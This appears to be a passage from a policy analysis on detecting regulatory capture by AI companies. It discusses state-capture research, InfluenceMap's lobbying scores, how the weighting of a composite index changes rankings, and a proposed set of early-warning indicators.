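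*Seize the State, Seize the Day* (Hellman, Jones and Kaufmann, 2000) distinguishes three activities. State capture is shaping laws and rules through private payments to officials, influence is shaping them without such payments, and administrative corruption is paying officials to bend existing rules. Firms' overall growth over three years was about ten percentage points lower in countries where state capture was common, though other differences between the countries could explain some or all of the gap.

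In the 1990s, large, established firms with ties to the state tended to have influence already, while newer firms with weaker ties were more likely to pay bribes. If legal lobbying works similarly, the companies that increase their spending fastest may be trying to catch up with rivals that already have good access. Ranking companies by spending growth would then draw attention to Anthropic and away from Google's older relationships. Bribery is a distant comparison, but it is another reason not to treat spending as a measure of influence.

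Under the survey's definitions, lawful lobbying by AI companies could never count as state capture. *State Capture Matters* (Kaufmann 2024) broadens the definition to include legal methods, and combines existing data into an index of state capture for 172 countries over almost three decades. Advanced economies look worse on this index than on traditional measures of corruption. A national score is too broad to detect capture by one industry, but the survey method would transfer well to AI. In an anonymous annual survey, researchers could ask small AI developers and regulators' staff whether a large company had changed a rule that affected their work. Some respondents would blame lobbying for decisions they disliked, so changes over time would be more reliable than the level in any one year.

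### What InfluenceMap does for climate lobbying

The think tank InfluenceMap scores about 600 companies and 300 industry associations on their climate lobbying. According to its *LobbyMap Methodology*, staff collect up to several hundred pieces of public evidence on each, including speeches, consultation responses and documents obtained under freedom of information laws. They compare each piece with policies that UN climate scientists or government bodies consider necessary to meet the Paris Agreement's goals.

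InfluenceMap scores each piece of evidence from −2 to +2. For example, a statement supporting a renewable energy law gets +1, and a letter urging a policymaker to adopt emissions standards gets +2. According to LobbyMap, the group's database, evidence expires after five years, and the newest evidence counts most.

InfluenceMap scores a company's policy position separately from how actively it lobbies. The position score runs from 0 to 100 and shows whether the company supports or opposes the benchmark policies. A third score covers the company's industry associations, giving more weight to those where it has a board seat. A score like this would help identify AI companies that favour regulation in public while their associations oppose it.

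InfluenceMap's benchmark would be the hardest part of its method to copy for AI. No body with the standing of the UN climate panel has set out which AI policies would meet an agreed goal, and the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what the goals should be. An AI version could measure companies against their own published commitments and laws already in force, though companies helped write some of those laws. InfluenceMap also acknowledges that its method can't assess how much one company affected a particular decision.

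### How weights can reverse a ranking

A combined index puts several indicators on the same scale, usually from 0 to 100, and then averages them. For each indicator:

scaled score = (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest) × 100

The lowest and highest values should be fixed in advance. If they come from the agencies in the sample, adding one extreme agency changes every agency's score.

The table compares two invented regulators. Higher scores mean more cause for concern. The scales run from 50% to 100% for meetings, 0% to 100% for violations and 0% to 50% for vacancies.

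| | Regulator A | Regulator B |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings held with industry | 90%, scaled to 80 | 60%, scaled to 20 |
| Known violations without enforcement | 30%, scaled to 30 | 80%, scaled to 80 |
| Technical posts vacant | 20%, scaled to 40 | 25%, scaled to 50 |
| Index with equal weights | 50 | 50 |
| Index with half the weight on meetings | 57.5 | 42.5 |
| Index with half the weight on violations | 45 | 57.5 |

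With equal weights, the two regulators tie. A looks worse if meetings get half the weight, and B looks worse if violations do. Anyone publishing an index should therefore also report its components and the results under several sets of weights. If the ranking changes with the weights, readers shouldn't rely on it.

Missing data can reward secrecy, as in the Tobacco Industry Interference Index. Suppose B stops publishing its enforcement record, which is its worst result. Its other two scores average 35, so B now looks much safer than A. InfluenceMap avoids this by giving no score when it has too little evidence. Another option is to calculate the index twice, with the missing value set to 0 and then to 100, which gives B a range of 23 to 57.

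### The shortage of agreed cases

The main obstacle to any early-warning system is the shortage of agreed cases of capture to test it on. Carpenter and Moss think the best US candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which airlines could enter the market until Congress abolished it. But they say that even in this case, proof that the airlines caused the harmful policy is still hard to find.

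Other famous cases of capture look weaker on closer study. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more frequencies to broadcasting, and later writers said it was protecting existing stations from competition. David Moss and Jonathan Decker found that listeners and radio manufacturers also supported the decision. Broadcasters were divided, and some were among the strongest supporters of opening more frequencies.

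The Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, had many of the usual warning signs of capture, including bribes and excessive gifts from companies. But Christopher Carrigan found broad public support for its emphasis on energy production, which legislators had built into the agency. An index would very likely have flagged the agency, but experts would still disagree about whether the warning was right.

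Even ten agreed cases of capture would give only a rough estimate of an indicator's detection rate. If the indicator flagged eight of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. To measure false alarms, researchers would also need comparable agencies that were not captured.

Researchers could partly avoid this problem by studying events with known dates. Banking, aviation and drug regulators make many more decisions than AI regulators do, so researchers could check whether a rise in industry meetings or a loss of technical staff tends to come before an agency overrules its experts. That would test whether the indicators predict suspicious events, but deciding whether those events amount to capture would still require evidence about the public interest and the industry's intent.

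### A minimum set

Six indicators would cover most of what spending records miss.

| Indicator | Update | Disclosure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that overrule technical staff in a company's favour | Quarterly | Staff recommendations, published with the final decision |
| Enforcement actions per known violation | Every six months | A log of reported violations and what the agency did about each |
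| Share of meetings held with industry, by subject | Quarterly | Dates, attendees and topics for senior officials, including in the United States |
| Technical posts filled, departures and testing budget | Every six months | Staffing figures from agencies and comparable ones from developers |
| How officials learn key safety facts | Yearly | A list of which facts are voluntary, required or independently checked |
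| Company proposals that appear in official drafts | At each draft | The text companies submit, with the name of the sender |

Lobbying and election spending should stay in the record as background, along with a yearly poll that repeats the same questions about specific AI policies. Agencies may need to delay or redact some staff advice to protect security or trade secrets, but they can still publish how many times they overruled their staff.

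Whoever runs the system should set the warning thresholds before seeing the data and take no money from the companies or agencies it covers. Officials will adapt to any published measure. If it tracks the share of meetings held with companies, for example, they may add short, token meetings with charities, so the record should include each meeting's length.

Because most warnings will be false, a warning should lead to a request for documents or an outside audit, not an accusation. The threshold for a response this modest can be low. Barnett expects AI companies' influence and society's dependence on AI to reinforce each other. If he is right, waiting for near-certainty would be harmful.

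Some of this work could start immediately, using the European Commission's meeting records and the companies' published proposals. The count of overruled technical advice would probably be the most informative indicator, but it depends on agencies releasing documents they now usually do not publish.
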